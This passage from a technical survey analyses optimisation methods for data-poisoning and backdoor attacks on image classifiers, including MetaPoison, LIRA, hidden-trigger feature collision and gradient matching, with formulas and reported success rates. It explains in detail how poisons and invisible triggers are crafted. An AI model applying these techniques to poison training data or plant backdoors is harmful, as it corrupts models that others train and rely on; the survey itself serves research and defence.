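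A different shortcut is to train the model fully but differentiate only through the last $K$ steps. In the example this gives $-0.4$, $-0.65$ and $-0.775$ for $K = 1$, 2 and 3, so the error halves with each extra step. Shaban, Cheng and colleagues (2018), in *Truncated Back-propagation for Bilevel Optimization*, prove that the error shrinks exponentially in $K$ if the training loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards by at least some fixed amount in every direction. They also show that a strong direct term can stop the method from ever reaching the right answer, as happens in the example. With $K = 1$ the attacker counts the full penalty on $\delta$ but only half of its benefit, and stops at $\delta \approx 2.78$. Without the penalty, the truncated hypergradient would be half the true size but would reach zero at the same place, $\delta = 5$. Data poisoning usually has no direct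 term, so truncation should do less harm there, at least where the training loss is convex.

The bias can be severe on real networks. In *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018) used unrolling to choose the training step size. Even when they looked 100 steps ahead, the method chose step sizes several orders of magnitude too small. In *Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers* (2018), heavily truncated gradients pointed away from the true gradient and moved a nearly optimal step size in the wrong direction. Both experiments tuned step sizes, which might be unusually sensitive to a short horizon, so they don't settle how much the bias matters for poisoned images.

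Differentiating through more steps is not always better. *Understanding the Curse of Unrolling* (2026) finds that the early steps can make the computed derivative worse, and that leaving them out or starting from a partly trained model reduces the problem.

### Running training backwards

Muñoz-González and colleagues used back-gradient optimisation to poison networks without storing the history of training. The method keeps only the final weights and recomputes the earlier ones during the backward pass by undoing each training step. They adapted it from Domke and from Maclaurin and colleagues, who had used it to tune training settings.

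The method works only if every update is a smooth function of the weights and the data. This is true of gradient descent on a smooth loss, but not of training a decision tree, which grows by making yes-or-no splits.

Undoing a gradient step is difficult because the step subtracts the gradient at the old weights, which the attacker is trying to recover. The published algorithm uses the gradient at the new weights instead. In the scalar example, stepping back from $\theta = 0.75$ gives 0.625, when the true earlier value was 0.5. The error is smaller for smaller steps. Muñoz-González and colleagues describe gradient descent with a fixed step size as exactly reversible, whereas Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, call stochastic gradient descent without momentum non-reversible. A small enough step does have a unique inverse, but finding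 it requires solving an equation each time.

Momentum makes training easier to reverse in exact arithmetic. The state then includes a velocity, a running average of past gradients, and subtracting the velocity recovers the old weights directly. But Maclaurin and colleagues found that this "fails utterly" on a real computer. Each step shrinks the velocity and rounds off its last digits, and the rounding errors grow exponentially as training is reversed. They solved this by storing only the lost digits. At a typical momentum setting, this took about 200 times less memory than storing the whole history.

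Even an exact gradient may be useless. When Maclaurin and colleagues trained a small network for 50 steps with a large step size, the final loss varied so erratically that its gradient was a poor guide to the overall trend. Engstrom and colleagues later replayed parts of training to reduce the storage needed, and changed the training procedure to make the gradients less erratic.

### Good results on small models, almost none on a deep one

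Muñoz-González and colleagues tested the attack on spam and ransomware detection, with 100 training examples and up to 20 poisoned ones. They compared two linear classifiers with a network with one hidden layer of ten units. Poisoning 15% of the spam training data raised the linear classifiers' error to as much as 30%, and the network's to 25%. These attacks aimed to reduce overall accuracy and started from mislabelled copies of training examples.

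The attack also worked on logistic regression trained to classify handwritten digits into ten classes. The overall error almost doubled when fewer than 6% of the training examples were poisoned. A more specific attack, which tried to make the model classify 8s as 3s, raised the error on 8s from about 20% to 50% with fewer than 4% of the examples poisoned.

They then attacked a convolutional network with more than 450,000 parameters, accounting for changes in all its layers. Koh and Liang had attacked only the top layer of their network. The training set had 1,000 images of three digits, and the attacker added ten poisoned images. The error rose slightly, but not significantly. The same number of poisoned images raised the error of logistic regression from 2% to 4.3%.

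Muñoz-González and colleagues suggested that deep networks might be more resilient to poisoning, but called their evidence preliminary. They had tested only one architecture, with a poison budget of about 1%. The result could be due to a resilient network, a poor hypergradient or too few poisoned images, and the experiment doesn't show which. Later researchers mostly took it as a failure of the method. *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020), for example, calls the attack on neural networks ineffective because it reduced accuracy by less than 1%.

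### MetaPoison

*MetaPoison* (Huang, Geiping and colleagues, 2020) returned to unrolling with a different goal, which was to make the victim's network misclassify one chosen test image. For example, to get a particular photograph of a bird classified as a dog, the attacker slightly alters some of the dog photographs in the training set, leaving their correct labels and the bird photograph unchanged. The victim then trains a new network from random starting weights. According to Huang and colleagues, no clean-label attack had worked in this setting before.

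MetaPoison unrolled only two training steps, whereas Muñoz-González and colleagues had used between 60 and 200. Such a short look-ahead worked because MetaPoison took it from many different networks.

The attacker doesn't know the victim's random starting weights or the order in which the victim's training will use the images. Someone tuning their own training settings has no such problem, because they run the training themselves. When Huang and colleagues optimised poisons against a single surrogate model, the poisons overfitted to its weights at that stage of training and failed to influence newly started networks. This is a natural result of following the hypergradient. It gives the best small change to the images for one particular set of weights, and that change can exploit quirks of those weights that no other network shares. The weights also keep changing during training, so a poison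 that pushes a half-trained network in the right direction may do nothing to the same network twenty epochs later. (An epoch is one pass through the training set.)

MetaPoison therefore minimises an average over $M$ surrogate models:

$$\min_{\delta \in \Delta} \; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} L_{\text{adv}}\big(\theta_m^{(K)}(\delta)\big)$$

Here $\theta_m^{(K)}(\delta)$ is the $m$-th model's weights after $K$ further steps on the poisoned data, and $L_{\text{adv}}$ is low when the model gives the chosen image the attacker's label. Huang and colleagues used 24 models, each at a different epoch. After every update to the poisons, each model trained for one more epoch on clean data, and any model that reached the last epoch started again from new random weights. Averaging over the models favours changes that help against all of them, because changes that help against only one mostly cancel out.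 *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2022) describes the back-gradient attack as unrolling for a fixed number of steps, and MetaPoison as the same procedure averaged over several models.

The paper's comparisons support this explanation. Poisons made with one surrogate model were ineffective, and success rose with the number of models until it levelled off at around 24. Restarting the models from new random weights raised the success rate from 51% to 60%. The number of unrolled steps mattered less. One step was too few, two to nine gave similar results, and twelve was slightly better.

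Huang and colleagues justify the short look-ahead partly by citing the theorem of Shaban and colleagues. The theorem applies only loosely, since it covers the last steps of a training run on a strongly convex loss, while MetaPoison looks a few steps ahead from the middle of training a deep network. They also argue, citing a 2018 paper by Franceschi and colleagues, that an exact hypergradient for one random training run leads to overfitting, and that a short look-ahead helps the poisons work on other networks. Their comparisons only partly support this argument, since twelve unrolled steps did no worse than two.

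Two training steps were never enough to change the label of the chosen image. In one run, the average surrogate loss fell from about 9 to about 4, but the image would have been misclassified only if the loss had fallen below zero. The attack worked because the poisons' small effects accumulated over the victim's 200 epochs of training. The surrogate loss stopped improving after about 25 updates to the poisons, but their success against newly trained victims kept rising up to 200 updates. Looking two steps ahead therefore gave useful guidance about the victim's final behaviour but did not measure it well.

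### Results, retests and cost

The main experiments used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. Huang and colleagues chose ten target images for each pair of classes and trained six victims per target. An attack succeeded if the victim gave the target exactly the label the attacker wanted. With 1% of the training set poisoned, or 500 images, the attack succeeded in 40% to 90% of cases, depending on the architecture and the classes. An earlier method, which makes poisoned images resemble the target in a network's internal features, never succeeded. Accuracy on other images barely changed unless the poisoned share reached 10%.

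The poisons also had some effect on Google's Cloud AutoML, a commercial service whose workings the attacker could not see. Huang and colleagues uploaded poisoned data to it and trained 20 models. More than 15% of the attacks succeeded at a budget of 0.5%.

Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) retested *MetaPoison* in *Witches' Brew*, a paper that shares several of its authors, and measured lower success rates, 35% on a small convolutional network and 42.5% on a larger one, again with 1% of the data poisoned. They trained the victim networks on randomly cropped and flipped images, which Huang and colleagues had not done in their main experiments. This may explain part of the difference.

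Averaging over 24 networks also took a lot of computation. Geiping and colleagues estimated that one attack required the equivalent of 8,893 epochs of ordinary training, more than 40 times what a victim in the original experiments needed. For ImageNet, which has over a million images, they estimated that an attack would take more than 500 days on a single graphics processor. Their own method, gradient matching, avoids unrolling and took less than four hours.

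None of these attacks planted a backdoor. Muñoz-González and colleagues aimed at overall accuracy or at one class of digit, and Huang and colleagues at chosen test images. Geiping and colleagues compare an attack on a chosen image to a backdoor that only that image can activate. MetaPoison did much less well when used to cause errors on test images in general, raising the error rate by only a few percentage points. Huang and colleagues suggest that targeting so many images places too many constraints on the poisons. A backdoor attacker also has to change the model's output on many images, but can add the same trigger to all of them.

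## Learning the trigger and the model together, from 2019

Huang and colleagues averaged over 24 surrogate networks because a data poisoner cannot know which network the victim will use. A model supplier doesn't have this problem because they run the training themselves. They can repeatedly adjust the trigger in response to the model's behaviour, then hand over the final model. From 2020 onwards, several groups used this control to train a classifier alongside a second network that produces triggers. Most of these methods use ordinary gradients without a response term, although later papers often call the problem bilevel. In LIRA, the best-known case, leaving out the response term is mathematically justified.

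### Choosing the trigger before the training

*Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks via Steganography and Regularization* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2019) formulates backdoor attacks as a bilevel problem whose inner problem is retraining an existing model. The survey by Cinà and colleagues gave nearly the same formulation three years later. The 2019 paper also notes that the outer loss depends on the trigger through the retrained model, which is what a response term measures.

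Neither of their two attacks computes this term, though. The first hides a string of text in the lowest-order bits of the pixel values, where the change is too small to see. The second optimises a faint pattern to strongly activate one neuron in the unpoisoned model, then retrains the model on images containing the pattern. In both attacks, the attacker finishes the trigger before retraining the model.

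Fainter triggers were harder for the model to learn. A longer string changes more bits, which makes the trigger easier to learn but alters the image more. On CIFAR-10, retraining took 300 epochs to converge with a string of 200 characters and 11 epochs with 600. On handwritten digits, attack success for the worst pairing of classes was only 68%. The optimised pattern exceeded 90% attack success on CIFAR-10 even when it was very faint, but on traffic signs it had to be much stronger to exceed 80%. A supplier who fixes the trigger first can't adjust it if it proves hard to learn.

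Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified Framework for Analyzing and Detecting Malicious Examples of DNN Models*, treated the trigger and the model as unknowns of the same problem. Given a clean model with weights $\theta$, the attacker looks for new weights $\theta'$ and a trigger $\delta$ that minimise

$$\|\theta' - \theta\| + \lambda\,\|\delta\|$$

The new model must agree with the old one on every ordinary input and disagree on every triggered input. The number $\lambda$ weights the size of the trigger against the size of the change to the model. This problem has only one level, but Jin and colleagues say it is difficult to solve directly, and they describe earlier attacks such as BadNets as ways to avoid doing so. They did not try to solve it because their paper is about detecting triggered inputs.

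### A different trigger for each image

Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, trained the trigger and the model together. They replaced the fixed trigger with a generator, a network that takes an image and returns a pattern made for that image. They wanted each pattern to work only on its own image, because many defences look for a single pattern that works on every image.

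During training, each image is randomly left clean, given its own trigger and the attacker's label, or given a trigger generated for another image while keeping its correct label. The third case trains the classifier to ignore triggers made for other images. The total loss adds the classification losses from all three cases and a diversity term. The diversity term is the distance between two images divided by the distance between their triggers, so it becomes large when the generator gives similar triggers to different images. Each iteration updates both the classifier and the generator to lower this total loss, so the method is a single-level problem with two sets of weights.

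The attacks succeeded 99.3% to 99.8% of the time on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs, and accuracy on clean images matched that of models trained without a backdoor. The classifiers also correctly labelled most images carrying triggers generated for other images, from 88% on CIFAR-10 to 97% on the traffic signs.

However, training failed easily. When Nguyen and Tran removed the diversity term, the generator produced the same pattern for every image. An image's own trigger was then identical to a borrowed one, so the loss assigned two different labels to the same picture. Accuracy stayed at 10% in all three roles, which is chance level with ten classes. Even with the diversity term, they kept training stable by first training the part of the generator that sets where the trigger goes and then freezing it. The finished triggers were also easy to see, and Nguyen and Tran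 left making them less conspicuous to future work.

### LIRA

In 2021, Doan, Lao and colleagues introduced *LIRA*, a method designed to learn triggers that people cannot see. They describe it as the first method to learn both the trigger function and the poisoned classifier, although Nguyen and Tran had already trained a generator and a classifier together. LIRA's novelty lies more in its strict limit on how visible the trigger can be and in its formulation of the problem.

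The generator $g_\xi$, with parameters $\xi$, produces a small change that the attacker adds to the image:

$$T_\xi(x) = x + g_\xi(x), \qquad \|g_\xi(x)\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

The second expression means that no pixel may change by more than $\epsilon$. Two losses measure how well the classifier $f_\theta$ does on clean and on triggered images:

$$C(\theta) = \sum_i L\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big), \qquad B(\theta,\xi) = \sum_i L\big(f_\theta(T_\xi(x_i)),\, \eta(y_i)\big)$$

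Here $\eta(y)$ is the label the attacker wants for an image whose true label is $y$. With this shorthand, LIRA's problem is

$$\min_\theta \;\; \alpha\, C(\theta) + \beta\, B\big(\theta, \xi^*(\theta)\big) \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \xi^*(\theta) \in \arg\min_{\xi} \; B(\theta,\xi)$$

with the visibility limit applying to $\xi$. For any given classifier, the inner problem finds the generator whose nearly invisible changes most reliably produce the attacker's label. The outer problem then looks for the classifier that does best on a weighted mixture of clean images and images altered by that generator. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positive numbers.

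LIRA alternates between training the classifier and training the generator, because solving the inner problem again for every small change to the classifier would take far too long. Each classifier step uses clean and triggered images with the generator held fixed, and each generator step holds the classifier fixed.

Doan and colleagues compare this process to training a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces images, another learns to tell them from real ones, and training can stall if either becomes much better than the other. In LIRA, each change to the generator gives the classifier a new and harder set of poisoned images. The classifier's decision boundary shifts to fit them, which can undo some of its progress on clean images. Training can also get stuck in a poor local minimum. For example, if the backdoor loss falls to zero very quickly, the classifier may improve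 only slowly on clean images.

Doan and colleagues made two changes to stabilise training. First, they kept the generator that supplies the poisoned images fixed for many classifier steps while training a copy of it, then replaced it with the copy. This was enough for handwritten digits. On the other datasets, the classifier still didn't reach the clean accuracy of a model trained without a backdoor, so they added a second stage in which they froze the generator permanently and trained only the classifier. They attribute the shortfall to the much longer training these datasets need. Even without a backdoor, a classifier reaches its best accuracy on the digits in two or three epochs but needs several hundred on the others.

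The second stage is no longer a bilevel problem, because the trigger function is fixed. The supplier trains the model on clean and triggered images, much as Gu and colleagues did with their patch.

### LIRA's results

Doan and colleagues compared LIRA with WaNet (Nguyen and Tran, 2021), which uses a different kind of trigger, a slight warping of the whole image. The warping is designed by hand and stays fixed while the model trains. The table gives clean accuracy and attack success when the attacker wants every triggered image to receive the same label. GTSRB is a collection of German traffic signs, and Tiny ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

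| Dataset | WaNet, clean accuracy | WaNet, attack success | LIRA, clean accuracy | LIRA, attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 99% | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94% | 99% | 94% | 100% |
| GTSRB | 99% | 98% | 99% | 100% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 57% | 99% | 58% | 100% |

The differences are only one or two percentage points, because the hand-designed trigger already worked almost every time. LIRA's lead was a little larger in a harder test, where the model should label each triggered image as the next class in the list. On the digits, LIRA reached 99% and WaNet 95%. On Tiny ImageNet they reached only 59% and 58%, but the model has to recognise the true class to give the next one, so success could hardly have gone far above the clean accuracy of 58%.

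LIRA's clearer improvement was that its triggers were harder to see. Doan and colleagues explained each attack to 40 people, then asked them to sort 25 traffic signs and 25 triggered copies into genuine and altered images. The participants were wrong 7% of the time for a visible patch, 28% for WaNet and 50% for LIRA, the rate expected from guessing.

LIRA's advantage over WaNet may not carry over to other networks. *PASTA* later ran both attacks on a vision transformer and again measured 100% attack success for LIRA on four datasets. But LIRA changed the images more than WaNet did on three of the four, about five times as much on CIFAR-10 and 17 times as much on CIFAR-100. *PASTA* proposes a rival attack, so its comparison may not show LIRA at its best. Still, the results suggest a learned trigger is not necessarily fainter than a well-designed fixed one.

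It is also unclear how much of LIRA's success comes from a planted backdoor. Ordinary classifiers are vulnerable to adversarial examples, and a generator optimised against a classifier might exploit weaknesses that the classifier would have had without a backdoor. Nguyen and Tran remark that triggers that vary from image to image are hard to distinguish from adversarial noise. The attack success rate does not separate the backdoor's effect from that of existing weaknesses. Measuring a similar generator's success rate against an honestly trained classifier would give a baseline.

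### Whether LIRA needs two levels

Doan and colleagues call LIRA's problem a constrained optimisation problem, and *PASTA* lists it as bilevel. It has the bilevel form, with one minimisation inside another. But the inner problem minimises only $B$, which also appears in the outer problem, so LIRA is the simple case in which nesting adds nothing.

$B(\theta, \xi^*(\theta))$ is the minimum of $B(\theta,\xi)$ over all permitted $\xi$, and $C$ doesn't involve $\xi$, so

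$$\min_\theta \Big[\alpha\, C(\theta) + \beta \min_\xi B(\theta,\xi)\Big] \;=\; \min_{\theta,\,\xi} \Big[\alpha\, C(\theta) + \beta\, B(\theta,\xi)\Big]$$

The right-hand side is an ordinary minimisation over the classifier and the generator together. The step is valid only if the inner problem is solved exactly, $\beta$ is positive and the visibility limit doesn't depend on the classifier. The inner solution doesn't have to be unique, because all the best generators give the same value of $B$. In data poisoning, by contrast, two models that fit the training data equally well can behave very differently on the attacker's targets.

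The response term disappears too, as it does in a min-max problem, wherever the best generator changes smoothly with the classifier. A small example shows why. Let $\theta$ be a model's sensitivity to some pattern, and let $\xi$ be the strength of the pattern, which must lie between $-1$ and $1$. Suppose the total loss is

$$0.1\,\theta^2 + (1 - \theta\xi)^2$$

where the first term is the cost to clean accuracy and the second is the backdoor loss. There are two cases:

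- At $\theta = 0.5$, the best pattern is $\xi = 1$, the strongest that the limit allows. If $\theta$ rises slightly, the best pattern is still 1, so there is no response to account for.
- At $\theta = 2$, the best pattern is $\xi = 0.5$, which brings the backdoor loss to zero. If $\theta$ rises slightly, the best pattern does change. But the backdoor loss is flat in $\xi$ at its minimum, so this change has no first-order effect.

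In both cases, holding the pattern fixed gives the true slope. The lowest total is about 0.091, at $\theta \approx 0.91$ and $\xi = 1$, and searching over both numbers jointly gives the same answer. If the inner solution is exact, a supplier, unlike a data poisoner, loses nothing by dropping the response term from LIRA's problem.

In practice the generator is never exactly optimal. Ablin, Peyré and Moreau (2020), in *Super-efficiency of automatic differentiation for functions defined as a minimum*, studied the resulting error in the gradient for problems of this type. They compared the simple formula, which treats the approximate inner solution as exact, with differentiation through the algorithm that produced it. Close to the minimum, the second method's error is roughly the square of the first's, so if the first were off by 0.01, the second would be off by about 0.0001. Both errors vanish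 as the inner solution improves. Because the result applies only near a minimum, it gives no guarantee for two neural networks in the middle of training.

### What remains difficult

LIRA is still hard to solve when written as a joint problem, because the joint problem is not convex. In the small example, the loss is convex in either $\theta$ or $\xi$ when the other is held fixed, but there are two equally good solutions, one with both numbers positive and one with both negative. Halfway between them, at $\theta = \xi = 0$, the total loss is 1, about eleven times the minimum. Gradient descent started there would stay there, since both slopes are zero: changing either the pattern or the model's sensitivity to it has no effect while the other is zero. The best pattern also jumps from $-1$ to $1$ as $\theta$ passes through zero, so the outer loss has a kink at that point and no derivative.

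A deep classifier and a generator have far more ways to end up in a poor solution. The two minimisations have the same lowest possible value, but the supplier cannot tell from this whether training will get near it.

The other difficulty is balancing the two learners. The comparison with generative adversarial networks is only partly apt, because the two networks there have opposed goals, while LIRA's classifier and generator updates are both meant to lower $B$. The conflict in LIRA is inside the classifier, which has to handle clean and triggered images with the same parameters. Doan and colleagues found that a larger $\alpha$ made clean accuracy converge sooner and a larger $\beta$ made the backdoor converge sooner, but that the final results were the same. This suggests that, in their experiments, the balance affected the speed of training more than its result. The relative speeds of the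 two networks can also upset the balance, and the experiments do not settle how much they matter.

### When the two levels have different losses

The argument for LIRA fails if the inner problem contains a term that the outer problem lacks. The generator then no longer minimises $B$ alone, so $B$ is not flat at the inner solution and the response term need not vanish. Several later methods have such an extra term but still use alternating updates that omit the response term. Whether this omission matters depends on whether the extra term involves the classifier.

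In *PASTA*, it does not. The attack fine-tunes a vision transformer, and the paper first writes down a single problem over the weights $\theta$ and a trigger $t$:

$$\min_{\theta,\,t} \; C(\theta) + B(\theta,t) + \alpha_1 A(\theta,t) + \alpha_2 V(t)$$

$A$ measures how much the trigger changes the network's attention, meaning the weight it gives to different parts of the image, and $V$ measures how visible the trigger is. *PASTA* makes a few small updates to the trigger, then a few to the model, and repeats, so that each adapts gradually to the other. It argues that minimising over both variables simultaneously can greatly increase the number of local optima, because every change to one alters the loss for the other. It also argues against optimising the trigger completely before training the model, because the trigger would then suit the original model's attention pattern, which changes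 during training.

The paper presents this as a way of solving a bilevel problem in which $V$ appears only in the inner objective. But $V$ does not depend on $\theta$, so removing it from the outer objective doesn't change the model's updates. The trigger's updates don't change either, so the procedure is alternating descent on the single-level problem with which the paper began. Alternating may lead to a better minimum than updating everything simultaneously, but it can't remove local minima from the loss. The argument for small alternating steps is reasonable, but the reported ablation (a test of what each ingredient contributes) varies the weights $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ and not the update schedule, so it doesn't test that argument.

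In *Marksman Backdoor*, Doan, Lao and Li (2022) train a generator that takes an image and any class the attacker names, and produces a trigger for that class. They report that hand-made triggers, one for each class, either noticeably reduced clean accuracy or did not work often enough. Their inner problem includes a term that involves only the trigger and rewards larger patterns within the visibility limit. They found that training converged very slowly when they updated the generator constantly, and that updating it less often than the classifier made training shorter and more stable.

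The two recommendations are compatible. *Marksman Backdoor* warns against changing the trigger at every step, and *PASTA* warns against fully optimising one variable before starting on the other. In their experiments, both keep the trigger fixed for one to a few passes through the training data. Unlike *Marksman Backdoor*, *PASTA* starts from a pretrained model that already classifies clean images well.

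*Backdoor Attack with Imperceptible Input and Latent Modification* (Doan, Lao and Li, 2021), however, includes in its inner problem a penalty $R(\theta,\xi)$ on the difference between the classifier's internal features for clean and for triggered images. The penalty depends on both networks because the classifier computes those features. At the inner solution, the gradients of $B$ and $R$ with respect to the generator cancel, but neither has to be zero. A full solution of the stated problem would therefore account for how the generator responds to each change in the classifier.

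The alternating procedure does not do this, nor is it descent on one joint loss, because it leaves $R$ out of the classifier's updates. If it converges, it stops at a point where no small change to either network alone would improve that network's own objective. That point need not solve the bilevel problem, just as the leader in the copying example did worse by treating the follower's choice as fixed. The method may still be an effective attack, and the paper reports high success rates, but those rates are weak evidence of how well the method solved the problem stated in the paper.

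*BadBone* also has a different loss at each level, with the victim's visual prompt in the outer problem and the poisoning of the model in the inner one. The attack alternates between the two, freezing one part while it optimises the other, and the paper describes this as an iterative approximation. Read literally, the formula makes the prompt the leader, so choosing it would involve accounting for how the poisoned model changes in response. A real victim, however, learns a prompt for a fixed model, so in this respect the alternating procedure is closer to what the victim does than the bilevel formula is.

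## Gradient matching and triggers that never appear in the training data, 2020 to 2022

Unlike the model supplier in LIRA, a data poisoner cannot adjust the attack while the victim's model trains. The attack is harder still if the poisoner must leave every label correct and keep the trigger out of the training data. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that methods designed for changed labels do not work when the labels are correct.

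Two attacks, published in 2019 and 2021, addressed both restrictions. In each, the attacker chooses an ordinary coloured patch as the trigger in advance and optimises only the training images. The network must learn from these images to respond to the patch, even though none of them contains it.

### Imitating a triggered image

Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2019), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, assume that the victim downloads a pretrained network, freezes most of it and trains a new last layer. The attacker wants images of one class, the source class, to receive the label of another, the target class. Let $\phi(x)$ be the network's internal features for an image $x$, meaning the numbers that one of its late layers produces. The attacker takes an image $s$ from the source class and adds the trigger to get $T(s)$, then takes a target-class image $t$ and alters it slightly into $z$:

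$$\min_{z} \; \|\phi(z) - \phi(T(s))\|_2^2 \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \|z - t\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

The poisoned image $z$ looks like a normal, correctly labelled picture of the target class, but its features are close to those of a source image with the patch on it. The last layer receives only the features, so training it to give $z$ the target label also teaches it to give that label to patched source images. Other researchers had used this technique, called feature collision, in 2018 to attack single test images. Saha and colleagues optimised a set of poisoned images together, and kept changing the source images and the patch's position as they did so, to make the backdoor work on new photographs and with the patch in any position.

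The problem has only one level because training on the poisoned data leaves the frozen layers unchanged, so the attacker doesn't have to predict their weights.

Saha and colleagues tested the attack on ten random pairs of ImageNet classes, adding 100 poisoned images to 800 clean ones from the target class. The classifier, which only had to tell the two classes apart, was still 98% accurate on clean images. On patched source images it was 44% accurate, compared with 99% for a classifier trained without poison. The same number of BadNets-style images, with visible patches and false labels, reduced accuracy on patched source images to 42%, so hiding the trigger made the attack only slightly less effective.

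With only two classes, though, random guessing would score 50%, so these figures don't distinguish a reliable backdoor from a classifier that labels patched images almost at random. In a more informative test with 20 classes, 69% of patched images from a chosen source class received the attacker's label. When the patch had to work on images of every class, the figure fell to 31%, compared with 5% for random guessing. Saha and colleagues attribute the drop to the variety of the images, which a small poisoned set cannot represent.

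The attack also weakened when the victim retrained more of the network. In an experiment that used features from an earlier layer, accuracy on patched images rose from 50% when the victim trained one layer to 65% when the victim trained three.

### Why feature collision fails from scratch

A victim who trains from scratch starts with random weights in every layer, so the network does not yet have the features that the attacker matched. It learns its own features during training, and the poisoned image may be represented in them as just a slightly noisy picture of the target class. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) tested Saha and colleagues' method on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the images poisoned, and measured an attack success rate below 3% when victims trained from scratch.

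*Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) describes feature collision in terms of gradients, which helps to explain both its success on frozen networks and this failure. For a linear last layer with weights $W$, the gradient of the usual classification loss on an image $x$ with label $y$ is

$$\nabla_W L = (q - e_y)\,\phi(x)^{\top}$$

Here $q$ is the list of probabilities that the network assigns to the classes, and $e_y$ is a list with a 1 for the class $y$ and 0 everywhere else. If the poisoned image and the patched source image have identical features, they also produce identical probabilities. If both also have the target label, their gradients are the same for any $W$. Training the last layer on the poisoned image then has the same effect as training it on a patched source image with a false label, which is what BadNets does. This fits the near-equal results of the two methods in Saha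 and colleagues' experiment.

When all the layers train, the parameters of $\phi$ change too. Two images with the same features under the old weights can produce different gradients for the earlier layers, and after a few steps their features differ. An attacker who wants the poisoned images to have the same effect as a mislabelled one during full training therefore has to match its gradient for the whole network.

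### Matching the gradient

Geiping and colleagues used gradient matching in 2020 to attack single test images. If the attacker could put the chosen image into the training set with the false label, each training step would lower the attacker's loss along with the victim's. The attacker can't insert a mislabelled image, but can alter correctly labelled ones until their combined gradient resembles the gradient the mislabelled image would have produced.

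Let $g_{\text{adv}}$ be the gradient of the attacker's loss with respect to the network's weights, and $g_p(\delta)$ the gradient of the training loss on the poisoned images, with their correct labels and perturbation $\delta$. Matching the two exactly at every stage of training is not feasible, because gradients vary enormously in size as training proceeds. Geiping and colleagues match only the direction, by minimising

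$$\mathcal{B}(\delta) = 1 - \frac{g_{\text{adv}} \cdot g_p(\delta)}{\|g_{\text{adv}}\|\,\|g_p(\delta)\|}$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. $\mathcal{B}$ is 0 when they point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they are opposed. The attacker computes both gradients on a surrogate model with fixed weights and changes only the images. Each update requires differentiating a gradient with respect to the pixels, but the attack needs much less computation than MetaPoison because it involves no unrolled training steps and none of the clean data.

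### Why alignment can stand in for the bilevel problem

Suppose the victim takes one step of size $\eta$ on the poisoned images, which moves the weights by $-\eta\, g_p(\delta)$. To first order, the attacker's loss changes by

$$-\eta\; g_{\text{adv}} \cdot g_p(\delta)$$

so it falls whenever the angle between the two gradients is less than 90 degrees. Differentiating this expression with respect to $\delta$ gives $-\eta\, g_{\text{adv}}$ times the mixed second derivative of the training loss. This is the response term from unrolling a single step, except that unrolling would measure the slope of the attacker's loss after the step instead of before it. The implicit formula has the inverse Hessian in the place of $\eta$. Gradient matching therefore keeps a rough version of the response term. It accounts for the poison's effect on the next step and ignores whatever later training does to amplify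 or undo that effect. (Using the cosine also removes the lengths of the gradients from the calculation.)

The method's resemblance to unrolling can't fully explain its success, because Huang and colleagues found that one unrolled step was too few for MetaPoison.

Geiping and colleagues also adapt a classical theorem about gradient descent. Let $g$ be the victim's full training gradient, $c$ the cosine of its angle with $g_{\text{adv}}$, and $\Lambda$ a limit on how fast the gradient of the attacker's loss can change. A step of size $\eta$ lowers the attacker's loss if

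$$\eta\,\Lambda < c\;\frac{\|g_{\text{adv}}\|}{\|g\|}$$

(This ratio is upside down in the published proposition but correct in its proof.) The paper concludes that the gradient of the attacker's loss shrinks to zero if the cosine stays above some positive number from a certain point in training onwards. The training steps must also not shrink too quickly, because training that stalls can stop anywhere. Even then, a zero gradient only means that the attacker's loss is flat at that point, and the model may still classify the chosen image correctly.

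Geiping and colleagues call continued alignment their strongest assumption. The attack secures it only at the surrogate's weights, while the victim's network passes through many others. It also secures it only for the poisoned images, and most of the victim's gradient comes from clean ones. A small example shows how much this second gap can matter. Let $g_{\text{adv}} = (3, 4)$, and let the average gradient of the poisoned images be $(4, 3)$, so that the cosine is 0.96. If 1% of the data is poisoned and the clean images have an average gradient of $(-0.1, 0)$, the full gradient is

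$$0.99 \times (-0.1,\, 0) + 0.01 \times (4,\, 3) = (-0.059,\, 0.03)$$

Its product with $g_{\text{adv}}$ is about $-0.057$, so a training step raises the attacker's loss despite the nearly perfect match. If the poisoned images had a gradient of $(8, 6)$, the cosine would still be 0.96, but the product would be about $+0.183$ and the attacker's loss would fall. The victim's training step depends on the gradient's length, which the cosine does not measure.

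Whether alignment lasts therefore has to be tested experimentally. Geiping and colleagues tracked it through the training of a ResNet-18, a common 18-layer image network. With poisoned data, the average cosine between the attacker's gradient and the victim's training gradient was positive in every epoch, as the theorem requires. With clean data, it was positive at first and then turned negative, so ordinary training worked against the attacker. They show this for only one pair of networks.

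### Results on single images

The clearest evidence for matching gradients instead of features is a comparison in which Geiping and colleagues changed only the objective of their procedure. On CIFAR-10, with 1% of the training images altered and the victim training a ResNet-18 from scratch, gradient matching succeeded in 90% of cases and feature collision in about 1%. On a six-layer network, the rates were 86% and 53%. Feature collision may work better on shallow networks, but that test also allowed pixel changes up to twice as large, so depth may not be the only reason.

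The attack was sensitive to how the victim processed the images during training. It succeeded every time when the victim used them unmodified. When the victim randomly cropped and flipped them, as most practitioners do, success fell to about 33%, but it recovered to 91% once the attacker's calculation included the same changes. On ImageNet, the attack succeeded in 80% of cases with 0.05% of the images altered. Geiping and colleagues also tried one poisoned ImageNet dataset on Google's Cloud AutoML. The attacker's label was among the model's top five predictions for the chosen image in all five training runs, but it came first in only one.

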